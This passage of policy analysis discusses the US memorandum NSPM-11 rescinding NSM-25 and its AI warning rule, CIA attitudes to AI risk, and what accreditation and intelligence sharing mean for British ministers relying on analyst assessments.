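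On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NSPM-11 rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". The campaign group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* points out that the 2024 framework was published along with NSM-25. The warning rule has therefore most likely been rescinded too.

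According to Crowell & Moring's legal summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, NSPM-11 orders the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to issue new policy on governing AI in these systems. That policy could restore the warning or leave it out. In the meantime, general standards on separating information from judgement still apply to American analysts, however they produce a report.

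Attitudes in Washington make strict accreditation less likely. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said of new technology, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Accreditation doesn't require a risk-free approach, and Ratcliffe is right that none exists. An agency can use a system whose flags are wrong a third of the time, as long as it has measured the error rate and tells the people who act on the flags what it is.

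American practice matters to British ministers because the two countries share intelligence. Hughes and colleagues' study excluded material from allies, and a British accreditation scheme would not cover an American analyst's chatbot. A British assessment could therefore rest on a chatbot's answer without the British analysts knowing, in which case they could not warn the minister.
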